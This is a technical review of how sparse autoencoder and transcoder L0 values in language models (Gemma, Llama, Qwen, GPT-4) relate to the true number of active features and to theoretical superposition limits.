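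BatchTopK selects active latents across a batch, so running the dictionary on a single input requires fixed thresholds instead, which can change L0. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained such a dictionary to use 360 active latents, but only 289 were active with thresholds. They had estimated each latent's threshold from the batches in which it fired. Because latents fire in bursts, those were the batches where it was most active, and the thresholds came out too high.

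Older SAEs use an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the latents' activations, multiplied by a coefficient λ, to the training loss. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active, but the resulting L0, the average number of active latents per input, can be measured only after training. The penalty also shrinks the activations of the remaining active latents. Gated SAEs avoid this shrinkage by computing which latents are active separately from how strongly they activate. JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a learned threshold and set any value below it to 0. Both still control L0 through a penalty.

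Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained JumpReLU SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models with the loss

squared error + λ · L0.

This loss implies a cut-off for what counts as active. The researchers scaled the activations to a mean squared length of 1. Suppose a latent has activation a, and its direction is at right angles to those of the other active latents. Turning it off raises the squared error by a² and lowers the penalty by λ, so an ideal SAE would keep it on only if a² is greater than λ. With λ = 0.0006, one of the values they used, a must exceed about 0.024, or 2.4% of the typical length of the activations. L0 excludes anything weaker, even if the network uses it.

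For Google's newer Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, replaced this penalty with one that aims at a target T:

λ · (2/T) · (L0 − T)².

A penalty that pulls L0 towards a target lets the trainer choose the approximate L0 in advance. But the pull weakens as L0 nears the target, while an extra latent still improves the reconstruction, so training can settle above the target. Zhuo and colleagues used the same kind of penalty for comparison, and their L0 stalled above the target, at 452.

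### A point on a curve

Since more active latents allow better reconstruction, an L0 value means little without the error that goes with it. Gao and colleagues measured this trade-off on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the share of variance left unexplained, with n latents in the dictionary and k of them active:

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the formula gives 42% unexplained at k = 32, 34% at k = 128 and 27% at k = 512. The second term doesn't depend on n, so even an unlimited dictionary would leave about 20% unexplained at k = 32 and 16% at k = 512. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, that a sparse dictionary can't capture.

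The fitted curve for GPT-4 has no value of k at which the error stops dropping and levels off, as one might expect if the model had a definite number of active features. The curve therefore gives no reason to prefer one value of k as the true count. However, a smooth formula could hide a slight bend, and this one holds only while k is far below the width of the model.

The curve also depends on the kind of SAE. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) trained SAEs on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Those with an L1 penalty had around 150 active latents, while TopK SAEs explained at least as much variance with 50. Both kinds were trained on the same language model, so the threefold difference came entirely from the SAEs.

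The most useful L0 also depends on how usefulness is measured. In tests on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that latents became harder to explain with short token patterns as k increased. The latents matched known properties such as sentiment or language better as k increased, but matched them less well again at k = 512, not far below the model's width of 768.

People choose an L0 that works for their purpose. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends an L0 of 30 to 60 for most users looking for features connected to a behavior. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the "canonical" versions of the older Gemma Scope SAEs, which have an L0 near 100, because people believe they are reasonably useful. Neither number is an estimate of how many features are active in the model.

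### Published values

Some newer dictionaries are transcoders. A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it predicts the output of a layer's MLP (the block of neurons that does much of the layer's nonlinear computation) instead of reconstructing its own input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

In the table, d is the width of the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. The widths for Gemma 3 and Qwen3 come from the models' published configurations. A dash means the paper shows the explained variance only in charts.

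| Source | Model and site | Width d | Latents in the dictionary | L0 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, residual stream, five sixths of the way through | Undisclosed | 131,072 | 32, 128, 512 | 58%, 66%, 73% (from the formula) |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, residual stream, layer 20 | 3,584 | 16,384 to 524,288 | About 50 | – |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, every layer, four sites | 4,096 | 32,768 and 131,072 | 50 | Roughly 65–75% (residual stream, three layers) |
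| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, every layer, four sites | 640 to 5,376 | 16,384 to about 1 million | Targets from 10 to 150 | – |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, cross-layer transcoder, TopK | 4,096 | 32,768 per layer | 360 over 36 layers | 73% |
| Zhuo and colleagues | The same, JumpReLU | 4,096 | 32,768 per layer | 452 over 36 layers | 68% |

The last column isn't fully comparable between rows. Most of these papers measure the error relative to always predicting the average activation, but He et al. measure it relative to predicting zero, which gives a higher percentage for the same error whenever the average activation is not zero.

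Variance is also a poor measure of how much the missing part matters to the model. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the model's performance on a common score where setting the activations to zero counts as 0%. But the altered model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The reconstruction error therefore contained a good part of what GPT-4 uses, and L0 leaves all of that out.

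### Layers, sites and model sizes

Most published suites can't show whether some layers have more active features than others, because the trainers used the same settings at every layer. Llama Scope has an L0 of 50 at all 32 layers by design. The transcoders in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* have L0 values ranging from 70 to 115 over the first 11 layers of Gemma 2 2B. But the researchers picked each transcoder by hand from several versions with different L0 values, so the variation reflects which versions were available.

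Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder for Qwen3-8B keeps the 360 highest-scoring latents per token across the whole model, so the number of active latents can differ between layers. Most of the layers from 10 to 22 had 12 to 14 active latents. Layer 16 had the most, with 14.4 on average, and the last layer had the fewest, with 0.9. The JumpReLU version also peaked at layer 16 but varied more, from 1.4 to 28.5. McDougall and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their multi-layer dictionaries, where the number of active latents rose through the network and dropped near the end.

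The middle layers seem to need more latents because they are harder to reconstruct. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer exactly 10 latents, the unexplained variance was 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Between layers 5 and 27, a layer's error in that test had a correlation of 0.85 with the number of latents it received when the layers shared a budget.

A layer of Qwen3-8B can have more active features than the ten or so latents counted for it, because latents from earlier layers also contribute to its reconstruction. With 10 latents in each layer, the reconstruction of layer 16's output can use 160 latents, and that of layer 36 can use all 360. A latent that starts early can be reused in every later layer, which also explains why the last layer needs fewer than one latent of its own and why layer 3 received 13.8 although its output is easy to reconstruct.

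Transcoders also need no latents for features that are in the MLP's input but don't affect its output, even though such features would still interfere in the AND constructions. Some of the transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 also have a direct linear connection from input to output, which handles part of the output without any latents. A transcoder with this connection can therefore have a lower L0 at the same error for the same MLP.

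The number of active latents in a residual-stream SAE is closer to what s means in the theory, because the MLP's neurons read from the residual stream. There is no clear evidence on whether more features are active there than at other sites. He and colleagues used an L0 of 50 at all four of their sites, and McDougall and colleagues used the same L0 targets at all of theirs, so their results can only show differences in error between sites. Lieberum and colleagues found similar shares of unexplained variance for the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs. Replacing the residual stream with its SAE reconstruction damaged the model's predictions more, which they attribute to all later layers getting their information through it. He and colleagues, however, report that their residual-stream SAEs generally did best.

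McDougall and colleagues aimed for the same L0 values in all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so those values don't show whether larger models have more features active at once. The best hint comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained SAEs with k = 32 on models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. This may be because the larger models have more features in total, more features active at once, or both.

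### From one token to the next

The limits on s apply to the densest input, but Lieberum et al. and McDougall et al. both report mean L0, which is a poor guide to the maximum. If the mean is 50, as many as one token in ten could have 500 active latents.

If latents fired independently, the count would stay much closer to its mean. Its standard deviation would be at most √50, or about 7, and only about one token in a million would have 88 or more active latents. But latents for related properties, such as "country" and "North America", tend to fire together, which makes unusually high counts more common. The real spread is presumably between these two extremes, and determining it would require the distribution of counts over individual tokens.

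A TopK SAE can't provide that distribution, because it activates the same number of latents on every token, whether a comma or the most informative word in a paragraph. Its maximum therefore equals its mean by design. The other kinds of SAE let the count vary. After training their TopK SAEs, He et al. replaced the TopK rule with a threshold, so that 50 became the average number of active latents (L0) instead of a fixed count. They then ran the SAEs on documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times as long as those used in training. By the last part of these documents, L0 had risen from 50 to 55 and the reconstruction error had risen by 12%. On a chat version of Llama reading real conversations, L0 didn't rise noticeably except at the final layer. These figures are averages over many tokens, so they could hide much larger differences between one token and the next.

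Researchers also leave out some of the most unusual tokens. Lieberum and colleagues excluded the special tokens marking the start and end of a text. Zhuo and colleagues discarded any token whose activations were more than 20 times as long as the average in its batch, and nearly all of these were the first token of a text. Excluding such tokens is reasonable when training a dictionary, but even the highest count of active latents on the remaining tokens wouldn't cover everything the network processes.

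A few latents that are nearly always on can also raise L0. The mean L0 is the sum of all latents' firing rates, so a latent that fires on 90% of tokens adds 0.9. Lieberum and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fired very often. McDougall and colleagues could eliminate every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens by adding a penalty against frequent firing. It is unclear whether frequent latents should count towards s, since a language model might treat "on" as the default for such a feature, as one of Adler and colleagues' toy networks did.

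### Why the active fraction misleads

Sparsity can also mean the fraction of the dictionary that is active on a token, which is L0 divided by the number of latents. This fraction, which is also the average firing rate of a latent, can make a model look extremely sparse. The error formulas depend instead on the number of active features s, the width d and, separately, the total number of features m.

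Llama Scope shows the difference well because its dictionaries of both sizes have the same L0 and describe the same activations, which have dimension d = 4,096. The calculation assumes that each latent is a real feature.

| | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latents (m) | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Active latents (s) | 50 | 50 |
| Fraction active | 0.15% | 0.04% |
| Typical interference, √(s/d) | 0.11 | 0.11 |

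The typical interference in a readout is the same for the larger dictionary, even though that dictionary looks four times as sparse. Having more features makes the network's task harder. The storage limit, s < d/(8 ln m), falls by about 12%. In the constructions that compute ANDs from overlapping inputs, having four times as many features doubles the noise in each neuron if the connection probability stays the same.

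Interference would be much worse if a constant fraction of latents were active. At 0.15%, the larger dictionary would have 200 active latents instead of 50, and the typical interference would double to 0.22. Anthropic's largest dictionary for its model Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, according to He and colleagues. At the same fraction, about 52,000 of them would be active on every token, nearly ten times the largest width in the table of published values.

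When dictionaries are trained with the same sparsity penalty, larger ones also have about as many active latents as smaller ones. Lieberum and colleagues used λ = 0.0006 for six dictionaries on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with sizes from 16,384 to 524,288 latents. L0, the average number of latents active per token, was about 50 in all six, so the active fraction fell from 0.3% in the smallest to 0.01% in the largest.

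The fraction also depends on whether it includes dead latents, which no longer fire. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were alive. Leaving out the dead ones nearly triples the active fraction without changing the number of latents active on any token. In Zhuo and colleagues' JumpReLU transcoder, 41% of the latents were dead.

The count also has to be compared with the model's width. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries with a target of 50 active latents for both the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models. If 50 features really were active in each, the typical interference would be 0.28 in the smallest model, which has a width of 640, and 0.10 in the largest, which has a width of 5,376.

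## Why L0 can differ from the number of active features

The interference figures for Llama Scope and Gemma 3 count every active latent as one active feature. But one latent can stand for several features, several latents can stand for one feature, and some features have no latent. Some of these errors make L0 larger than s, the number of active features, and others make it smaller. Researchers have most directly examined the error that comes from the choice of L0 itself, because an SAE trained with the wrong L0 learns the wrong directions.

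### Training with the wrong L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial activations with known features, so they could count how many were on. Their smallest toy model has five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is on 40% of the time, so the average number on per input, which they call the true L0, is two. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

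A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. L0 was then lowered to 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per input. Training started from the correct solution but moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the first feature. When the correlation was −0.4 instead, this component was negative. In a language model, a latent for "French poetry" might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

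SAE latents mix features because doing so lowers the reconstruction error. Suppose an SAE can use only one latent per input, and there are two features. The first is on alone in 40% of inputs, both are on in another 40%, and neither is on in the remaining 20%. A latent that points exactly along the first feature misses the second whenever both are on, which gives an average squared error of 0.4. Tilting the latent towards the second feature, in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4, cuts the error to 0.154. The tilted latent is somewhat less accurate when only the first feature is on, but it reconstructs the input almost exactly when both are on. In that case L0 is 1, although two features are active.

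Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if some inputs have more active features than the SAE can use. But the proof covers an SAE without bias terms, for which mixing in a positive amount of a missing feature always reduces the error, whereas the SAEs trained in the experiments mixed in a negative amount when the features were negatively correlated and nothing when they were uncorrelated. This is probably because the trained SAEs have a bias, which can make up for the average contribution of the missing features, so that mixing features reduces the error only when they are correlated.

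A larger toy model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again learned the features. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for frequent features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, the SAE had more active latents than it needed and converged to a degenerate solution. Some of its latents mixed features, but many were still correct. An L0 that was too low was also harder to correct during training. SAEs whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 recovered the features, while SAEs whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong latents.

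Reconstruction error does not reveal this. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features limited to five at a time had an error of 4.88, so choosing the one with lower error at the same L0 would mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

### An estimate for language models

In a real model nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions overlap more. The researchers measure this overlap by averaging the absolute cosine over all pairs of latent directions. In the toy model with 50 features, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still roughly lowest there when they put the features in superposition by reducing the space to 40 dimensions.

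They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents and many L0 values on two small language models. As L0 falls, the average overlap stays fairly low at first and then jumps. The table gives the L0 just before the jump, or the L0 at the minimum overlap where that is clearer.

| Model and layer | Kind of SAE | L0 suggested by the average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | BatchTopK | About 200, at the edge of a wide flat region |
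| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | About 200 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | 250–300 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7 | BatchTopK | About 200 |

The same L0 values also gave the best results on a benchmark of over 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a simple classifier can detect a labeled property from a few latents, such as 16. This agreement with the average overlap is useful evidence because the labels come from people, not from the dictionary's geometry. But the L0 that makes labeled properties easiest to detect doesn't have to equal the number of active features.

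Most open SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a public catalog, have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. If they are right, the average number of active features could be 200 when the L0 is 50. In Gemma 2 2B, which has a width of 2,304, the typical interference would then be 0.29 instead of 0.15.

The estimate of 200 is much less certain than the toy results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the average overlap is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding an exact optimum. A low overlap also doesn't prove that the latents are right, since a dictionary of random directions would have an average overlap of only about 0.017 at this width. The measure is therefore mainly useful for comparing SAEs trained in the same way.

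There may not be one correct L0 for all latents. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma 2 2B seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. BatchTopK makes this problem worse by applying a single threshold to all latents. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, did much better on the probing tasks at high L0.

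The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. When the toy SAE had only 25 latents for 50 features, overlap was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most frequent features, rather than at 11. If Gemma 2 2B has many more than 32,768 features, 200 could therefore also be too low.

Later work by Chanin complicates the search for a correct L0. Shi and colleagues report that in a 2026 audit, he tested dictionaries of 4,096 latents on a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Different L0 values gave the most accurate directions and the most accurate firing. Accurate firing matters more for estimating s, but the average overlap measures only directions.

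A method called Approximate Feature Activation also suggests a higher count. It assumes that the true features are as close to orthogonal as possible. For each input, it adds latents until their combined length is close to that of the activations. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the resulting L0 is much higher than most practitioners consider practical, although a setting in the training loss may affect it.

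### Splitting and absorption

Even with a well-chosen L0, latents may not match features one to one. In feature splitting, a general latent in a small dictionary becomes several more specific latents in a larger one. For example, "country" might become "European country" and "Asian country". L0 doesn't change if only one of the specific latents fires on a token, but it rises by one if the general latent remains and fires too. In that case, L0 overstates s, the number of active features, unless the network also represents the specific property.

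*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) found both general and specific latents at the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. Some promote next tokens that start with a particular letter, and others promote tokens that start with a longer string such as "br". In the paper's examples, the single-letter latents are active on 11–16% of tokens and the narrower ones on about 0.6%. Each narrow latent adds only about 0.006 to the mean L0, so splitting can greatly enlarge a dictionary without changing L0 much.

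Absorption makes L0 lower than the number of active features. It occurs when one feature implies another, as "Canada" implies "country". A dictionary can represent "Canada" with a single latent that points along the sum of both features' directions, and leave the "country" latent off for that token. In the earlier example with two features, the second feature never appears without the first, so a dictionary with one latent for the first feature alone and one for the sum of the two gives an exact reconstruction. The average L0 is then 0.8, although an average of 1.2 features are active.

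Because the reconstruction is exact, the undercount doesn't show up in the reconstruction error. The token "Canada" also implies "North America", "noun" and "starts with C". In principle, one latent could absorb all of these and stand for five active features. Larger dictionaries seem more prone to absorption. In a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs that Shi and colleagues review, going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse for every type except Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together. L0 stays at about 50 in Gemma Scope dictionaries of very different sizes, so it could be undercounting active features by more as the dictionaries grow.

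SAEs can also lower L0 by learning a latent for a combination of unrelated features. A latent for "country and starts with C" would replace two active latents with one. But if the network had computed this AND, the AND would also be a feature, and the correct count would be three. We can't tell from the dictionary alone whether a combination was introduced by the SAE or is an AND that the network uses.

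### Latents that are active on many tokens

Some latents fire so often that they hardly fit the idea of a sparse feature. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, and they tested whether dense latents are a side effect of training. They took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents' directions from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents, dense latents appeared as before.

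The dense signal is therefore present in the network's activations, not just in one SAE. Penalizing frequent firing, as Gemma Scope 2 does, can remove the dense latents but not the signal, which the SAE must then represent with other latents or leave out.

Dense latents make up a noticeable part of L0. Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents for initial letters at layer 25 and report that these were 20% of the dense latents there, implying a total of about 105. Each is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so they add at least 10 to the mean L0. Layer 25 is the model's last layer, where dense latents are more common than in the middle layers.

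Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An SAE latent can't be negative, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs one latent for each sign. If only one of the two fires at a time, the pair adds at most 1 to L0 and the count is right. Gao and colleagues saw similar pairs in GPT-2 small, but they suspect that the less active latent cancels unwanted activations of the other. Both latents would then be active at once, and L0 would count two latents for a single direction.

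Some dense latents track the position in a sentence or text, some respond to content words such as nouns and verbs, and some affect how spread out the model's next-token predictions are. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of them. They think some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features, in which case L0 would undercount the active features. The dense latents could also span the right subspace even if none of them matches a direction the network uses.

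A quantity such as position has a value on every token, so it is never off. A network could give each such quantity its own dimension to keep it from interfering with anything else. Even without pairing, 105 latents would need fewer than 5% of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. If the network did this, the limits on s would apply only to the remaining features, and L0 would be too high by the number of active dense latents. Neither study measured whether the network separates them this way.

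TopK SAEs can also undercount dense features. The two densest latents that Gao and colleagues examined in GPT-2 small track position in the text and are active on about 40% and 35% of tokens. Both would apparently have been active more often if the TopK rule had not cut off their smaller values.

### Weak activations and the missing part

L0 gives a latent that is barely active the same weight as one at full strength. Interference depends on strength. If the active features have values a₁, a₂ and so on, the typical interference in a readout is

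√((a₁² + a₂² + …)/d).

If ten features are active at strength 1 and 90 at 0.1, L0 is 100, but their squared strengths add up to only 10.9, so the interference is the same as from about 11 features at full strength. Gao and colleagues found an example of uneven strengths in GPT-2 small, a latent with a large value on the first token of a text and much smaller values wherever else it fires. L0 counts all of these activations equally, so it can greatly overstate the number of features that matter for interference. Correcting for this would require the distribution of activation strengths, not just the mean L0.

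L0 can also be too low, because it omits active features too weak for the SAE to include. In the Gemma Scope SAEs with an L0 of about 50, features below the cut-off each contribute less than 0.0006 of the activations' squared length. If together they made up a fifth of it, there would have to be more than 330 of them, many more than the 50 or so that L0 counts.

These weak features would still add little interference. If the missing part is 30% of the squared length, a typical value for the SAEs in Llama Scope, including it would raise the typical interference by about 20%, whether it consisted of 100 features or 10,000. If the 50 active latents were equally strong, this would be like raising s from 50 to about 71.

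Gao and colleagues' test on GPT-4 suggests that the missing part may matter more for what the network computes. A circuit that needed a weak feature would have to amplify it, which would also amplify the interference from stronger features. But part of the error may not consist of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a 2024 finding by Engels and colleagues that SAE errors may be partly nonlinear, and adding more directions would not account for the nonlinear part.

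### Whether a sparse dictionary is evidence of sparse features

All these corrections assume that a language model's activations are sums of a few features. A low L0 doesn't establish this, because SAE training forces L0 to be low. For example, a TopK SAE with 50 active latents will have an L0 of 50 even if it is trained on pure noise.

How well the 50 latents reconstruct the activations is more informative. By a rough calculation, if the activations were 4,096-dimensional noise with no preferred direction, the best 50 of 131,072 random latents would explain about 14% of the variance. The SAEs in Llama Scope explain roughly 65–75% with the same numbers, although the average activation accounts for part of this. Real activations clearly have structure that this noise lacks.

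That structure need not consist of sparse features. If most of the variance lay in 50 dimensions that were all in use on every token, every feature would be dense, but an SAE could still reconstruct the activations fairly well with about 50 active latents. A stricter control would use Gaussian noise with the same average and correlations between dimensions as the real activations. If an SAE reconstructed this noise as well as it reconstructs real activations, at the same L0, the sparsity would come from the method. Shuffling each dimension's values across tokens is a weaker control because it also destroys those correlations.

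The available controls mostly test whether latents are meaningful, not whether features are sparse. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares SAEs trained on ordinary language models with SAEs trained on models whose weights are random. It scores latents by how well a short description predicts when they fire. Trained and random models had similar scores, and both differed much more from a control that used fresh Gaussian noise for each token than from each other. Latents can therefore seem interpretable even if the network has learned nothing.

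Most of these SAEs were TopK, so L0 was the same by design for trained and random models and couldn't be used to compare how sparse their activations were. The paper also points out that Gaussian noise should become less Gaussian, and perhaps sparser, as it passes through the layers, so some sparsity could come from the architecture rather than training.

Another control keeps the trained language model but restricts what the SAE can learn. According to Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) froze the encoder or the decoder at random values, or kept the decoder's directions close to where they started, and trained the rest of the SAE normally.

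| Test | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a property from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one property by editing latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last two rows match results for Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 160. An SAE with largely random directions can thus have 160 active latents per token and pass common tests almost as well as an ordinary SAE, even though those 160 latents are not a count of the network's features.

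Other tests do distinguish learned dictionaries from random ones. When researchers edited a few latents to try to control GPT-2 small's behavior on a specific task, an SAE with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than one with a learned decoder. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned chess from game transcripts, and used the latents to reconstruct the board. The best SAEs scored 0.85, against 0.01 for SAEs trained on a random transformer. The SAEs evidently pick up information the network has learned, but they miss some of it, since simple classifiers trained directly on the activations scored 0.98.

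An SAE can have the correct L0 and still learn the wrong latents. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, giving each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 features had a latent that pointed in nearly the same direction. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features in the same setting, so the failure depends heavily on the kind of SAE.

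An L0 that stays about the same when the training settings change would be better evidence for a definite number of active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this in their toy model with a true L0 of 11, where the L0 of JumpReLU SAEs stayed close to 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties. They didn't report a similar plateau for language models, but average overlap jumped near an L0 of 200, where probing performance also peaked. The training objective doesn't require the two to coincide, so their agreement is some evidence for a definite number, though weaker than a plateau. Running the same tests on a randomly initialized network would help show whether the jump depends on learned features, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only trained language models.

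## Comparing the measured counts with the limits

No published work seems to have compared the limits on s with measured counts of active latents. The closest is a remark by Hänni and colleagues about the total number of features, m, rather than the number active at once. They estimate that a layer of width d can compute with about d² features, and suggest that SAE dictionaries should grow at the same rate.

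Llama-3.1-8B is convenient for this comparison because He et al. trained SAEs on all of its layers. Its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and each MLP block has 14,336 neurons, according to the model's published configuration. The storage limits depend on the residual stream's width, and the one-layer AND limits depend on the number of neurons. The theorem for deep circuits uses a single width for both.

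### Llama-3.1-8B and the limits

The AND limits below leave out constants and logarithms. The storage limits include them and assume 32,768 features, the size of the smaller Llama Scope dictionaries.

| Task | Limit on s | At width 4,096 | At width 14,336 | Does an L0 of 50 exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep circuits of ANDs | d^(1/6) | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| One layer of ANDs, error terms as published | d^(1/4) | 8 | 11 | Yes |
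| One layer of ANDs, tighter count, every input | d^(1/3) | 16 | 24 | Yes |
| One layer of ANDs, tighter count, typical inputs | √d | 64 | 120 | No |
| Storage, every input | √(d/(8 ln m)) | 7 | – | Yes |
| Storage, typical inputs | d/(8 ln m) | 49 | – | Barely |

The TopK dictionaries from He and colleagues have an L0 of 50, or 55 in long documents. Their SAEs with an L1 penalty have an L0 of about 150, which exceeds every limit in the table. The limit for deep circuits is also generous, because it assumes no more features than dimensions. For 32,768 features at width 4,096, the same theorem allows only two to be active at once.

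The limits leave out constant factors, which could change the figure in any row. The √d rule allows 120 active features for 14,336 neurons, but the worked example for a layer of that size handled only about 10.

For storage that works on every input, the estimated limit can vary widely. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that a width of order s²·log m is enough for linear readouts that work on every input. Ignoring the constant factor, this gives about 20 active features at width 4,096. Their proof requires any two directions to overlap by less than ε/s. The largest overlap was 0.09 when He and colleagues placed 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions. With that overlap and ε = ½, the proof covers only five active features.

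Garg and colleagues also prove that the width must grow almost as fast as s² for any choice of directions and readouts. But this theorem applies only when s^(3/2) is less than ε·√(m/5). For ε = ½ and 32,768 features, that limits s to at most 11, so the theorem doesn't directly rule out s = 50.

Llama's MLP neurons also differ from those in the theorems. Each one computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a smooth variant of the ReLU, and multiplies the results. This suits the task because the product of two values that are 0 or 1 is their AND. A rough calculation, assuming random weights and an ordinary ReLU on one of the sums, gives a typical error still proportional to s/√d, but with a constant near 1. With 14,336 neurons and a separate coordinate for each input feature, the error is 0.08 with ten active features and 0.42 with 50, compared with 0.23 and 1.15 for plain ReLU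 neurons with random weights. Almost three times as many features can therefore be active for the same error, though 50 would still be too many for reading every pair.

### The case that real inputs are too dense

An L0 of 50 exceeds most of the limits, and the true count may well be higher. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests on smaller models suggested about 200 active features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 latents evidently leave out something the model uses, because replacing the activations at layer 15 with the larger dictionary's reconstruction raised the language-modeling loss by 0.162. If the loss is in the usual natural-log units, the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about 15%.

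Storage alone is already close to its limit. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, gives a bound with explicit constants for random feature directions. All readouts are within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2s/ε²)·ln(2m/δ),

provided that interference is the only source of error. For 32,768 features, ε = ½ and δ = 1%, a width of 4,096 is enough for 32 active features. Fifty would need a width of about 6,300.

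This bound is conservative. A Gaussian approximation closely matched the failure rates in Vompa's simulations when failures were rare. For 4,096 dimensions, it gives the averages below, where a false reading is an inactive feature that reads above ½.

| Active features | Typical interference | False readings among 32,768 features | False readings among 16.8 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 51 |
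| 55 | 0.12 | 0.3 | 130 |
| 150 | 0.19 | 145 | 75,000 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 385 | 200,000 |

The last column uses d², Hänni and colleagues' estimate of how many features a layer can compute with. Shi and colleagues note that this estimate is informal, not a theorem. If it is right, storage with 50 active features would produce about one false reading for every true one. With 32,768 features and the same 50 active, about nine inputs in ten would have no false readings. At 150 active features, storage fails for either number of features, even before the network computes any ANDs.

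These figures assume that all active features have the same strength, that the directions are random, and that every readout must be correct. Each assumption is a reason to think the comparison is too pessimistic, and so is the universal AND task itself.

### Needing only some of the ANDs

A model probably doesn't need the AND of every pair. In the worked example, 10 active features produced about 2,700 false ANDs because the layer had to compute the AND of 537 million pairs. If later layers read only 32,768 of those ANDs, chosen without regard to the wiring, the average number of false ones among them falls in proportion, to about 0.2. With 20 active features, it falls from about 290,000 to about 18.

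A shorter list doesn't remove the noise from overlapping inputs. A neuron that reads n features along their directions in the residual stream picks up noise of about √(ns/4,096), because each of the s active features overlaps slightly with each of the n directions. If a neuron can tolerate typical noise of ⅓, the margin in the error-correction layer, it can read at most 4,096/(9s) features, and each AND takes two of them.

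| Active features | Features one neuron can read | ANDs per neuron | ANDs in the layer, with four neurons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 22 | 80,000 |
| 50 | 9 | 4.5 | 16,000 |
| 150 | 3 | 1.5 | 5,400 |
| 200 | 2 | 1 | 4,000 |

With 50 active features, ANDs can still share neurons, but averaging each AND over four neurons removes nearly all of the gain over the 14,336 ANDs the layer could compute with one neuron each. With 200 active features, a neuron has room for only one AND.

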